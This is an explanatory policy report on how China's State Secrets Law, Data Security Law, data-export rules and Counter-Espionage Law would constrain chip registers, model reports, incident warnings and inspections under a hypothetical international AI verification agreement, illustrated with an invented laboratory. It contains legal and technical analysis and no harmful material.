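# How China's secrecy and data laws would constrain transparency under an international AI agreement

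## What an AI agreement would ask China to disclose

China is home to several of the world's leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), and Chinese law limits what those companies and the officials who supervise them may tell foreigners. Researchers, mostly in the United States and Britain, have proposed ways for states to check each other's promises about matters such as how many specialised chips a country holds, which AI models its companies train and what those models can do. Any of these methods would give outsiders some information about the country being checked. In China, some of that information may count as a state secret, some may need a regulator's permission before it crosses the border, and a foreigner who gathers it may come under the law against espionage.

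No AI treaty with inspections exists. The closest thing is the dialogue that Washington and Beijing agreed to in September 2026, which includes a channel for warning each other of AI incidents, as ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reported from both governments' statements. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government has announced a duty to report or to admit inspectors. Any account of how an agreement with inspections would fit with Chinese law is therefore hypothetical, and has to rest on researchers' proposals, current statutes, and what happened when other foreigners (auditors, weapons inspectors, health investigators) sought information in China.

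### The duties in the proposals

Most of the detail comes from two documents published in 2025. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, contains a full draft treaty with the United States and China as founding members of its governing council. The draft is strict because it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants a halt to the race for AI far beyond human ability. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues for the think tank RAND, leaves open what the rules should be and examines how compliance could be checked.

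*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight such proposals. Seven include on-site inspectors, and seven include a register of chip locations. Six include challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspected sites. Five include tamper-proof cameras, five include reports on how chips are used, and four rely on interviews and other human sources. Some of the proposals share authors (Aaron Scher contributed to three), so their agreement means less than it would if they were independent. The comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out legal and sovereignty problems, including those Chinese law would raise.

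Nearly all the schemes are built on a duty to declare chips, because chips are physical and countable. The draft treaty would require each state to find every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Within 120 days, the state would send the inspectorate, the international body that checks compliance, a register of each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where it has them, and the links between them. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips, even inside its own borders. Operators would report to their government, which would report to the inspectorate. Outsiders could not compile the register on their own. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI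 chips to a company and attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming an owner. Baker and colleagues think such lists are less sensitive than any information about what the chips do. They concede that a hostile state could use the lists to pick targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union still exchanged the locations of their nuclear bases.

Declaring training runs would require much more disclosure. Training sets a model's internal numbers, and its scale is usually measured in operations, the individual calculations that chips perform. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require a report before any run above 10^22. The report would contain all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the total operations. Inspectors from both the United States and China would then have to be physically present and approve the run in writing.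 Because the data may include classified material, trade secrets and health records, the proposal would require supervised reading and access logs, and would ban carrying storage devices out of the building.

Baker and colleagues would also have companies declare their code, training data, user data and model weights, the numbers learned in training that let whoever holds them run and alter the model. But they would route all of it through secure hardware that runs an agreed test and releases only a small result, such as pass or fail. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes running automatic classifiers over every prompt and answer to detect forbidden research. Disclosure under such a rule would cover what members of the public have typed as well as information about the developer.

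A model report is a written account of a model's size, training computation, test results and safeguards. Among the possible rules that Baker and colleagues list is one requiring developers to disclose all their frontier models, with the computation used to train them, their test results, or both. The company writes the report, its government receives it, and the other party reads it. If the other party doubts the report, it can ask to run the model itself. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses how states could test each other's models and identifies three difficulties: making sure that the tested model is the real one, keeping the test secure for both sides, and designing tests that measure what matters. The draft treaty goes further, requiring a state to hand over checkpoints whenever the inspectorate asks. These are saved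 copies of the model, including its weights, so the inspectorate would receive the product itself.

An incident warning would describe what an AI system did, when and to whom, and would pass from company to government and then from government to government. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents to them, and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. The first report may be only a paragraph long, but the evidence behind it can include thousands of user records. Compliance would also be hard to check, because a government that received no warning could not tell whether an incident had occurred. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, concludes that states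 could not today verify an agreement to detect and respond to AI emergencies, and answers only "maybe" on whether they could after five years of serious effort.

Inspections differ from all of these because inspectors see a site directly, before a Chinese office can remove sensitive details as it could from a written declaration. Scher and Thiergart describe international inspectors who visit data centres, count the chips and set up security cameras. Under the draft treaty, the council can call up to 20 challenge inspections of a state each year. The state must open the suspected site within 24 hours to a team that both sides have approved. While the inspectors wait outside, foreign officials may search people and vehicles that leave. On-site inspection is an old practice, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates it as deployable now, though labour-intensive. Video would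 be somewhat less intrusive. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) classes remote video inspection as relatively established and as invasive only while someone installs the equipment.

Monitoring devices replace inspection visits by sending measurements from the building to the inspectorate. Scher and colleagues list tamper-proof cameras, readings of power, heat and network traffic, mechanisms on the chips, and rerunning declared work to check whether it gives the declared result. Baker and colleagues describe taps that intercept the data passing between chips. By their own account, most of this equipment does not yet work against a determined state. The draft treaty allows lighter physical access and more automation at sensitive sites. This is a form of managed access, meaning inspection under agreed limits that protect unrelated secrets.

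Staff interviews would disclose what individual researchers know. The draft lets American and Chinese officials question researchers who have worked on restricted subjects, though the researcher's home state may oversee the interview. The inspectorate may also track where these researchers work and place auditors inside selected organisations. The draft voids any confidentiality contract that would stop an employee from reporting a violation, and requires states to protect employees who report one. Baker and colleagues count interviews among the simplest tools but also among the least certain, because their reliability depends on whether people can lie undetected. The person being interviewed may have neither a lawyer nor written clearance to disclose information.

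Scher and Thiergart write that increased access can often take the place of technical methods that are still immature. An agreement signed soon would therefore depend on foreigners entering facilities and asking questions, while one signed after years of engineering could rely more on sealed devices that release only a yes or a no. The earlier agreement would be harder to reconcile with China's secrecy and espionage laws.

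### The company, the state and the path between them

A treaty binds states, but companies hold the information about their models. In Baker and colleagues' scheme, the party that must prove its compliance may be a private institution or a government that constrains the companies on its territory. A Chinese filing would probably go from the developer to a national authority (the office that a state names to collect declarations and receive inspectors), then to the inspectorate, and then to the other parties. Under the draft treaty, the inspectorate automatically passes everything it receives to the United States and China and may not filter it. A Chinese official signing a declaration would therefore have to assume that someone in Washington would read it, and an American official would have to assume the same of Beijing.

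Each handover of information is a separate legal act. A developer exports data if it uploads a report to a foreign server, but not if it files the same report with a Chinese ministry. If the ministry then forwards the report under a treaty, the state is disclosing it, and the state has powers over its own secrets that companies lack. A developer, for example, cannot waive a classification that a government body has imposed. A ministry's signature on a treaty also does not necessarily protect the developer's staff when they answer an inspector's questions, unless domestic law has been changed to match.

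When a company declines to show a log and cites the law, it is hard for the other party to tell whether the company is hiding something, the state told it to refuse, or its lawyers are being careful. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors may treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of violation. If AI inspectors did the same, they would treat ordinary legal caution as evidence of guilt, but if they didn't, anyone violating the agreement could use the law as an excuse.

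### Four bodies of Chinese law

China's State Secrets Law dates from 1988, and its latest revision took effect on 1 May 2024. It protects state secrets, which are matters of national security or interests that a Chinese body has formally classified and that only a limited group may know for a set time. Article 64 also covers work secrets, which is less sensitive information that public bodies must still keep confidential. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection and its local offices (together, the secrecy administration) oversee classification.

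The Data Security Law took effect on 1 September 2021 and grades data by the harm a leak could do. Core data, the most protected class, concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, people's livelihood or major public interests. Important data, the class below, are data whose leak may endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Enforcement is divided among sector ministries, the police and state security organs, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of data and online services.

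The Ministry of State Security and its local bureaus enforce the Counter-Espionage Law of 2014. A revision in force since 1 July 2023 widened the definition of espionage, which had centred on state secrets and intelligence, to include other documents, data and materials related to national security or interests.

China's rules on sending data abroad are spread across several texts, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law, the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, and detailed measures that the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) issued in 2022 and 2024. Certain exporters must pass a CAC security assessment before the data leave the country.

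These four sets of rules have different triggers, and a single file can fall under all of them. The State Secrets Law applies when information is classified, the Data Security Law when a leak could cause harm, the export rules when data crosses the border, and the Counter-Espionage Law depending on the conduct of the person who collects or supplies the information.

The United States also has secrecy laws that could limit disclosure, which Scher and colleagues list in explaining how it could implement an agreement. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons has been secret from the moment anyone creates it, even a private citizen. Under the "deemed export" rule, an American company needs an export licence to share controlled technology with a foreigner, even in its own office. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets agencies forbid an inventor to publish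 or even use an invention. At least some of these restrictions would affect a Chinese inspector in a Californian data centre, and Scher and colleagues expect that military and intelligence agencies in any country may resist monitoring of their computers. Harack and colleagues assume, as a precaution, that AI agreements will involve state secrets on every side. The important points of comparison are who may classify information, how broadly they may do so, and whether anyone can contest the decision.

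### The example laboratory

This section illustrates the duties with an invented Chinese developer and round figures. The developer has built a model with 2.4 trillion parameters (the learned numbers that make up the model weights) and used 3 × 10^26 operations to train it. That is 100 times the 3 × 10^24 that Scher and colleagues give for DeepSeek-V3, a real Chinese model. It is also 300 times the level at which their treaty would ban training outright, so the example assumes a milder agreement, under which a developer may train such a model but must report on it, warn of incidents and admit inspectors.

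The laboratory runs a site with 100,000 AI chips. It uses 90,000 and leases a hall with the other 10,000 to a government agency. An H100 chip performs 989 trillion operations a second at the usual 16-bit precision. If each chip at the site matches an H100 and runs at half that speed, the laboratory's 90,000 chips need about 78 days for the training run. The leased hall could repeat that run in a little under two years, and it would pass the threshold for the draft treaty's ban in less than two and a half days.

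An inspectorate therefore could not leave out the hall, even though it is the part of the site that the Chinese government would least like to open. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites can reliably detect facilities of about 10,000 H100s or more, but a hall of that size inside a site ten times larger would probably show no separate outline. Baker and colleagues would have chip owners declare ownership and users declare use, so the laboratory would report the hall and a state agency would report what happens in it.

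The laboratory's model report includes the results of cyber tests, which measure how well the model can break into computer systems. A foreign government would want these results more than anything else in the report, because they indicate how dangerous the model would be in the wrong hands and hint at what Chinese agencies could do with it.

Finally, after an incident, the laboratory holds logs on 30,000 users, 12,000 of whom told the model details about their health. A first warning to another government does not need to include any of these records, but anyone trying to reconstruct the incident would ask for them.

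At two bytes per number, the weights would take up about 4.8 terabytes and fit on one storage drive, while the chips fill a building. The items also differ in who holds them and who would receive them. The table lists the duties that apply to each item. Whether Chinese law permits the transfer is a separate question for each one.

| Item at the example laboratory | Duties that reach it | What would move | From whom, to whom |
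|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and training computation (2.4 trillion parameters, 3 × 10^26 operations) | Declaring training runs; model report | A few figures and a description; under the strictest proposal, also sight of the code and training data | Laboratory to national authority, then to the inspectorate |
| Model weights | Testing that follows a model report | Permission to run the model, or a copy of it | Laboratory to the inspectorate's testers |
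| Cyber test results | Model report | Scores, and possibly the tests themselves | Laboratory to national authority, then to the other party |
| 90,000 chips in the laboratory's own halls | Declaring chips; inspections; monitoring devices | Register entries, inspectors' counts, sensor readings | Laboratory to national authority and inspectorate; devices report to the inspectorate directly |
| 10,000 chips in the leased hall | Declaring chips; inspections; monitoring devices | The same, together with the tenant's identity and its use of the chips | Laboratory as owner and government agency as user, to national authority and inspectorate |
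| Incident logs on 30,000 users | Incident warnings | A summary at first, user records later | Laboratory to its government, then to the other government |
| Health details of 12,000 of those users | Incident warnings, if investigators ask for full logs | Sensitive personal records | Laboratory to its government, then possibly abroad |
| What the engineers know | Staff interviews; protection of whistleblowers | Spoken answers | Individual employees to foreign officials |

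## Deciding whether information is a state secret

Before a Chinese laboratory or ministry gives any information to an inspectorate, someone has to decide whether that information is a state secret. That decision determines who must approve the transfer and how a mistake could be punished. Article 2 of the State Secrets Law includes formal classification in its definition of a state secret, so sensitive information that has not been classified is not yet a state secret, although officials can sometimes classify it late.

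Most of the procedure is in two other texts. The State Council's *中华人民共和国保守国家秘密法实施条例* (2024), in force since 1 September 2024, sets out the cabinet's regulations for implementing the law. The secrecy administration's *国家秘密定密管理规定* (2025), in force since 1 May 2025, gives more detailed rules for the officials who classify information. The law itself appears unchanged since its 2024 revision, which is still the latest listed in JETRO's *中華人民共和国国家秘密保護法* (2026), a translation that Japan's trade promotion agency updated in March 2026.

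### Subject matter, level and time limit

Article 13 of the *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (National People's Congress, 2024, English version) lists seven kinds of matter that can be secret: major policy decisions on state affairs; national defence and the armed forces; diplomacy and foreign affairs, including secrets that China has promised other countries to keep; economic and social development; science and technology; state security work and criminal investigations; and any other matter that the secrecy administration determines to be secret. Such information can be secret only if a leak could harm national security or interests.

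Almost anything important about frontier AI could meet that test. Models are products of science and technology, the AI industry matters to economic development, and hacking ability concerns state security. An AI agreement could also create new state secrets. If the United States filed a confidential model report with Beijing, Chinese officials could classify it as information covered by China's confidentiality obligations to other countries.

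Detailed lists of secret matters for each sector set narrower limits. The secrecy administration writes them, alone or with the ministry concerned, and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, writes the military ones. Each list has a catalogue that gives an item's name, secrecy level, maximum term of secrecy, permitted readers and the tier of government that produces it. Officials must give a listed item the level stated in the catalogue. But the authorities publish the lists only "within a relevant range", and a list can itself be secret. A foreign government may therefore be unable to check whether any list mentions AI models, chip clusters or cyber tests.

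Information is classified as top secret if a leak would do extremely serious harm, secret if it would do serious harm, and confidential if it would do ordinary harm. The maximum terms are 30, 20 and 10 years respectively, unless special provisions allow longer. If officials mark a level but don't give a term, either in the marking or in a written notice, the maximum applies. Even ten years is probably longer than today's AI models will remain useful.

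The 2025 rules also name information that officials may not classify:

- matters that the public needs to know about or take part in;
- work secrets, trade secrets and personal privacy;
- information that is already lawfully public, or whose spread nobody can control;
- anything that laws, regulations or state provisions require officials to publish.

The ban on classifying trade secrets matters most for AI companies, since a developer's design choices, training methods and weights normally start out as trade secrets. However, the rules give no test for telling a trade secret from a secret of science and technology, so an official who believes a leak would harm the country has room to classify the information.

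### Who may classify

The law puts most duties on state organs and on organisations that deal with state secrets, which can include private companies. Few of them may classify new information. Central and provincial bodies may classify it as top secret, secret or confidential, and bodies in cities with districts may use only the lower two levels. These authorities can authorise other bodies in writing to classify information, usually for no more than five years, and those bodies cannot pass the power on. A body can apply for this authorisation if it often produces secrets, which the 2025 rules define as an average of at least six a year over the past three years. The police and state security organs set secrecy levels within their own field of work.

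In each body, the head is responsible for classification and may designate other people to do it. The official handling the matter proposes a level, a term and a group of permitted readers, and the responsible person approves the proposal. They must record in writing who proposed and approved it and on what basis, then mark the document. The State Council's regulations require them to do this when the secret arises.

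A body that works with someone else's secret has to classify anything it produces that summarises, compiles or elaborates on the original. The limits on classifying power do not apply to this derivative classification, so a contractor with no power to classify its own ideas may still have to classify a report it writes for a ministry.

The body that classified a matter, or its superior, can change the classification level, let more people see the information or declassify it early. China's central leadership could therefore clear almost any civilian information for disclosure under an AI agreement if it wanted to. However, the office that collects declarations may not be the body that classified the information. Under the 2025 rules, an outside organisation that needs a secret for its work must get the consent of the body that classified it. A national authority compiling a register of chips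 would need this consent to obtain any classified entries, even before sharing them with foreigners.

### Unclear, disputed and combined information

New technology will often be missing from the lists. When a matter seems to meet the legal test but appears on no list, the body that produced it must provisionally assign a classification level, protect the information at that level and report the case within ten working days. Cases provisionally classified as top secret, and all cases from central bodies, go to the national secrecy administration, and the rest go to its provincial offices. The administration then has ten working days to decide.

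The procedure can therefore take about four weeks, during which the information cannot be disclosed. That is well within the 120 days that Scher and colleagues' draft treaty allows for a first chip register, but longer than the 14 days' notice it requires before chips are moved and the 24 hours it allows for opening a suspected site. Unless China decided in advance whether such information was secret, an official could follow Chinese procedure exactly and still put the country in breach of the treaty.

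A covered body that disagrees with an existing classification can object to the body that made it. If it receives no response or an unsatisfactory one, it can take the matter to the secrecy administration. Until there is a decision, everyone must protect the information at the highest level that any party claims. The regulations set no deadline for resolving objections, and they do not give foreign governments, or companies that hold no state secrets, a right to object.

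Combining harmless facts can also produce a state secret. Article 36 of the 2024 law requires covered bodies to tighten control over data that become state secrets when merged or linked. Under the 2025 rules, if merged data reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the legal test but are not on any list, the body must protect them first and then ask the central ministry responsible for the sector. The rules give no figure for precision or scale and no deadline for the ministry's answer.

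The example laboratory shows how little merging this might take. Its site has 100,000 chips, and it reports using 90,000, so anyone who sees both figures knows that another user has 10,000. With power readings for the whole site and the laboratory's own job schedule, an analyst could estimate when the government agency in the leased hall is using the most computing power, even if neither set of records is secret on its own. The same could apply to the draft treaty's chip register. The address of one data centre may be common knowledge, but the register would show most of the country's computing capacity, and Beijing could reasonably conclude that it is secret even if none of its individual entries are.

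### The 2024 revision and work secrets

The 2024 revision did not change the definition of a state secret, the seven categories, the three levels or the maximum terms. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets 2024 Revision Comparison Chart* (2024) shows that most of the additions concern procedure and technology, including the rules on derivative classification, merged data and secrecy review before publication. Covered bodies must now review their secrets every year instead of "regularly". The revision also wrote the Communist Party's leadership of secrecy work into the law.

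Some of the changes could make disclosure easier. Officials may now mark the particular passages that are secret, which would let them release the rest of a model report. The lists must also follow principles of necessity and reasonableness. Lawmakers and local representatives had asked for precise lists to prevent excessive classification, according to a legislative committee's report that Geotechnopolit translates in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* But one check on the lists weakened, because the secrecy administration may now write them alone. The old text, the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2010), required it to write them with other central departments.

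The law also lets the national or a provincial secrecy administration grant the power to classify information where the normal route is unavailable. *China Revised the State Secrets Law*, a client note from the American law firm WilmerHale, warns that such delegation leaves companies unsure whether any given item is secret and will increase self-censorship. The warning is partly justified, because the 2025 rules let the administration use this power whenever it sees a need. But central and provincial bodies could already authorise others to classify information under the 2010 law.

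Work secrets caused more alarm. Article 64 applies to matters that a covered body produces or obtains in performing its functions, and that are not state secrets but would cause "certain adverse effects" if leaked. The 2023 draft defined the harm more specifically, as hindering the body's work or damaging national security or the public interest. The final text leaves the details to separate rules. The implementing regulations ask central state organs to define the work secrets of their own sectors and file the definitions with the secrecy administration. Officials who leak work secrets face disciplinary action in serious cases.

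WilmerHale fears that "work secrets" could be read widely enough to include what companies learn through ordinary research and due diligence. It points to the 2023 raids on consulting and due diligence firms in China and the detention of their staff. Geotechnopolit argues that the duty to protect work secrets falls on government bodies and their personnel. Civil servants have had to keep work secrets since a 2005 law, and the United States has a comparable class of sensitive but unclassified government information. *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, a note from the law firm Morrison Foerster, says the revision mainly affects state agencies and enterprises with access to state secrets, but that foreign companies dealing with them should handle what they receive with care.

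The narrow reading fits the text better, because Article 64 places the duty on covered bodies, and only for information connected with their functions. Later rules support this reading. Henan province's *河南省保守国家秘密管理办法* (2025), in force since February 2026, also gives the duty to state organs and organisations involved with state secrets. The narrow reading still leaves some risk, because a company with one secret contract is a covered body, and Geotechnopolit concedes that the vague wording worries foreign businesses for good reason. The revised Counter-Espionage Law already requires companies and individuals to keep confidential any counter-espionage work secrets they know of.

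Even the narrow reading would affect an AI agreement, because work secrets can include information that a public body *obtains*. When the example laboratory files its model report, the ministry could treat its copy as a work secret. The laboratory could still discuss its own figures, but the official responsible for passing them on would need permission. Declassified information may not be publishable either. Under the Henan rules, a former state secret that meets the definition of a work secret must become one, and nobody may publish it without the consent of the body that first classified it.

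### Giving a state secret to a foreign body

The 2010 law was fairly clear about who could approve sharing state secrets with foreigners. Under Article 30, a covered body that needed to provide a state secret in its dealings abroad, or whose foreign staff needed to know one, had to ask the competent department of the State Council or of a provincial government for approval. It also had to sign a secrecy agreement with the recipient.

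Article 37 of the 2024 law requires covered bodies to act "in accordance with relevant state provisions", but does not name an approving department or mention a secrecy agreement. It also applies to organisations that foreign bodies have set up inside China, so an inspectorate's office in Beijing would count as a foreign recipient. Article 44 of the implementing regulations requires the body to carry out a review and assessment, sign a secrecy agreement and make sure that the recipient meets the secrecy requirements, but the regulations do not name the approving department either.

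Morrison Foerster expected further rules, perhaps modelled on those for exporting data. In the meantime, Beijing could name a single office to clear disclosures under an AI agreement without amending the law. Until it does, an official who receives a request from an inspectorate cannot tell from the law or the regulations whose approval would protect him.

The law also forbids anyone to mail or ship a document or storage device containing a state secret out of China, and requires official approval to carry or transmit one abroad. Top-secret copies may not leave China unless the state makes a special provision. Even with permission to see a top-secret file, a foreign inspector might therefore have to read it in China, in a room that meets secrecy standards.

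Publishing information can be simpler than disclosing it confidentially. Under Article 20, if a body decides to publish something it had kept secret while making a decision, official publication ends the secrecy, so nobody needs a secrecy agreement with a foreign recipient. If the body concerned agreed and its secrecy review cleared the text, China could release a short public summary of a model this way more easily than it could send the same summary privately to Washington.

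Penalties for leaks range from disciplinary action to life in prison. Article 57 provides for disciplinary action and the confiscation of illegal gains for acts such as unlawfully holding secret documents, sending secrets over unprotected networks and mentioning them in private correspondence. Companies that do secret work can lose their licences. In serious cases, an online service that fails to remedy a leak or cooperate with an investigation faces a fine of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan, and the responsible managers face up to 100,000 yuan each. Article 62 refers crimes to the criminal courts without setting a sentence. Under the Criminal Law, unlawfully supplying state secrets or intelligence to foreigners ordinarily carries five to ten years in prison, and ten years to life in especially serious cases.

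In a leak case, investigators can ask the secrecy administration whether the information was secret and at what level. The administration has 30 days to answer and can take another 30. An engineer who answered an inspector's question about unmarked information might not learn whether it was officially secret until after the investigation had begun.

### What the example laboratory holds

Article 5 obliges every enterprise and citizen to guard state secrets. A private developer usually acquires such secrets through work for the state, and having advanced technology does not by itself mean that it holds any. An agency that buys classified services must first determine their secrecy level, then sign a secrecy agreement with the supplier. The supplier must have existed in China for at least a year, have no criminal record and no leak in the past year, and use Chinese nationals for the classified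 work unless the state provides otherwise. Four kinds of work also require a secrecy licence: making or destroying classified documents, integrating classified computer systems, developing weapons, and building classified military facilities.

Article 8 requires only the covered bodies defined in Article 7 to appoint secrecy staff, so a developer selling a chatbot to the public would not have to. WilmerHale reads the law more broadly, and writes that every organisation must appoint such staff, whether or not it is likely to see a state secret.

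The table classifies each item on the assumption that the example laboratory paid for the model itself, ran its own cyber tests and did no secret work apart from leasing out the hall. A further assumption is that the government agency told the laboratory which facts about the hall are secret. These classifications are inferences from the legal texts, and an official with access to the unpublished lists might classify items differently.

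| Item | Probable status | Reason | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size and training computation | Not a state secret | The laboratory produced the figures for its own business, and officials may not classify trade secrets | High |
| Model weights | Not a state secret | Normally a trade secret; this would change if the training data were classified or a state body had commissioned the model | Moderate |
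| Cyber test results | Not a state secret in the laboratory's hands | A state security body that repeated the tests could classify its own results | Moderate for the laboratory's scores, low for a government assessment |
| 90,000 chips in the laboratory's halls | Not a state secret | Ordinary commercial equipment, though a national register that includes it might be secret | Moderate |
| 10,000 chips in the leased hall | The tenant's use of them is a state secret; their number is uncertain | The agency has the power to classify its own activities, but others may already know the number | High for use if the tenant is a military or security body, low for the number |
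| Incident logs on 30,000 users | Not a state secret | Business records, except for any entry in which a user typed a state secret | High for the logs as a whole |
| Health details of 12,000 users | Not a state secret | Officials may not classify personal privacy | High |
| What the engineers know | Depends on the subject | Engineers who maintain the hall may know secrets; those who worked only on the model probably do not | Moderate |

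Information that is not a state secret may still be important data, which the Data Security Law protects separately, or may need a security assessment before it leaves China. This is most likely for the weights and the health records.

The cyber results are the hardest to settle. A score showing that the model solved 70 of 100 public test problems is difficult to call a state secret. A list of the flaws it found in software that Chinese power companies use would be much easier to classify, because a leak could cause obvious harm. Both could appear on the same page of a model report. Marking the secret passages would solve that problem, but only if a covered body had produced or taken charge of the page, because the laboratory cannot classify its own results.

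### Over-classification and late claims

Officials can be punished for classifying too much as well as too little. The 2025 rules call for secrecy to be as narrow and precise as possible. An official who wrongly classifies something faces correction and criticism, and disciplinary action if the consequences are serious. But the risks are still uneven, because releasing a real secret could lead to prison, while withholding an ordinary fact from a foreign inspectorate would rarely have consequences that Beijing measured.

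Suppose a ministry official receives the laboratory's cyber scores and finds nothing on any list that covers them. His safest choice is to provisionally classify them as confidential and report the case. The scores then stay protected for up to four weeks, and if the secrecy administration agrees, they can remain secret for ten years. The inspectorate receives nothing, even though the official has broken no rule. Superiors and the secrecy administration can correct a wrong classification, but someone has to alert them, and the inspectorate has no formal way to do so.

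Secrecy claimed only after a request arrives is easier to detect in principle, because classification should leave a written record and a marked document from the moment the secret arises. Bodies with classifying power must also keep a table of the secrets they produce and file it with the secrecy administration. If inspectors ask for the leased hall's power readings on Monday and the agency first calls them secret on Wednesday, records from before Monday should exist if the readings were already classified. An agreement could let inspectors request the date and level of a classification without the contents. A laboratory could also protect itself by publishing its basic figures early, since officials may not classify information that is already lawfully public.

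A late classification date would not prove bad faith, because officials who overlooked a secret have a duty to correct the mistake, and superiors may classify a matter that a lower office left unclassified. Combined data pose a particular problem because the request itself may bring the facts together. The agency in the leased hall could truthfully say that nobody had classified the site's power readings before, and that they became sensitive only when an inspector asked for them alongside the laboratory's job schedule.

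## Clearing data to leave China

A company may need a regulator's permission to send information abroad even if no official has classified it. The Data Security Law and the export rules cover ordinary business files, including records that are probably not state secrets, such as the example laboratory's model report and incident logs. A separate provision forbids anyone in China from giving data to foreign courts or law-enforcement agencies without approval. It could apply to sharing data with an inspectorate even if the data never leave the building.

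### Core data and important data

The National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) applies to any record of information, electronic or not. Article 21 puts core data under "a stricter management system" but does not describe it. The law does not define important data, and the law firm Arnold & Porter (2025) notes that the working definition comes from the CAC. The definitions of core and important data both mention national security, so a company cannot tell from the wording alone which class its data belongs to.

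The state decides which data counts as important. A coordinating body under the Communist Party's national security leadership works with ministries on a national catalogue of important data, and each region and ministry draws up a more specific catalogue for its own area or sector. The ministries supervise data security in their sectors, while the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates the rules for data on networks.

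These powers overlap. Nigel Cory, a trade consultant who is critical of Chinese data policy, says in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2026) that the CAC is both a state regulator and an organ of the party's Central Committee, so outsiders cannot reliably tell whether its decisions reflect regulation or party direction. In April 2026, Cory knew of no publicly documented direct contact between the CAC and any US government agency. Chinese diplomats could therefore agree on a model report with Washington even though the CAC, which controls data exports, had taken no part in the talks.

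The 2024 national standard GB/T 43697 gives ministries a common method for building their catalogues. Cory writes that ministries must follow it, but the "T" marks it as a recommended standard. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* (2026) notes that such standards are widely used but not legally enforceable.

Several sectors now have detailed rules. Morrison Foerster's *China's New CBDT Regime* lists cars, finance and telecommunications, and Mondaq's *从个保合规审计到重要数据安全风险评估* (2026) adds education and health. Six government departments issued a guide for financial information services in June 2026. According to *从原则到细则* (Duan, Quan and colleagues, 2026), the guide sets numerical criteria for when a collection of personal information is large enough to count as important data.

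None of these rules is written for AI developers. Legal 500 identifies the CAC as the principal AI regulator and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology as the promoter of the industry, and either could plausibly write a catalogue for AI developers. The car industry suggests what one might contain. A 2026 list from the Beijing Municipal Government for the city's free-trade zone includes undisclosed major flaws in vehicles, as well as critical infrastructure security plans and system layouts that an attacker could exploit. The list of flaws that the example laboratory's model found in power companies' software would closely match these entries, but the model's score on a public test would not.

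### When no catalogue names the data

A company must identify its own important data and declare them to the authorities. But the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) does not require it to put data through the security assessment for important data unless a ministry or region has told it that the data are important or has announced this publicly (*Provisions on Promoting and Regulating Cross-border Data Flows*, 2024, Article 2). According to the law firm Loeb & Loeb (2025), the CAC will not punish a company for failing to recognise important data before then.

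The important-data rules would therefore let the example laboratory send its model's size and training computation abroad today, unless it has received such a notice. A notice could arrive at any time. The laboratory would then have two months to apply for an assessment if it wanted to keep exporting the data, and China Briefing's *China's Cross-Border Data Transfer* reports that the CAC has ruled out extensions. A developer could file two annual model reports without difficulty and then need permission for the third.

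The label also brings new duties within China. Since 20 August 2026, companies that handle important data have had to assess the risks every year and report to their regulator within 20 working days of finishing. The telecommunications regulator, police and state security authorities also see the reports. National Law Review's *China Newsletter* (2026) explains that changing cross-border transfers or starting to train AI on the data may require an extra assessment. A laboratory that began sending important data to an inspectorate would therefore be describing the arrangement to the same state security authorities that investigate espionage.

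Core data are harder to clear. The 2026 risk assessment rules leave them to separate provisions that the authorities have not yet specified, and the export rules contain no specific procedure for them. If Beijing put its national chip register in this class, a company could not tell from the published rules how to send its part of the register abroad. The state could still make a political decision to hand over the register.

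Article 24 of the Data Security Law also lets the authorities review any handling of data that may affect national security, and their decision is final.

### How the export rules changed

The CAC's first general system for clearing data exports, which took effect on 1 September 2022, was strict. Its security assessment measures required a company to pass an assessment before exporting any important data, or any personal information if it held data on at least a million people. A smaller company needed an assessment once it had sent abroad the personal information of 100,000 people, or the sensitive information of 10,000, since 1 January of the previous year. A Chinese company whose chatbot had two million users would have needed one to send a single user's log to a foreign investigator.

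A rule from 2023 let smaller exporters use a standard contract drafted by the CAC instead. The March 2024 provisions relaxed the whole system. They dropped the test based on how many people's data a company holds, shortened the counting period to the current calendar year, and raised the limit for ordinary personal information from 100,000 people to a million. They also let free-trade zones publish lists of restricted data, and companies in those zones can export anything not on the list without using any of the CAC's routes. The 2024 provisions override the older measures where the two conflict.

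The State Council's Network Data Security Management Regulations, in force since 1 January 2025, raised much of this system to the rank of a cabinet regulation. They require regions and ministries to produce their catalogues. They also let a company export personal information when a statutory duty requires it. If Chinese law required AI developers to report incidents to an inspectorate, a developer could try to rely on this ground. No such duty exists, and a treaty obligation on the state might not count as a duty of the company.

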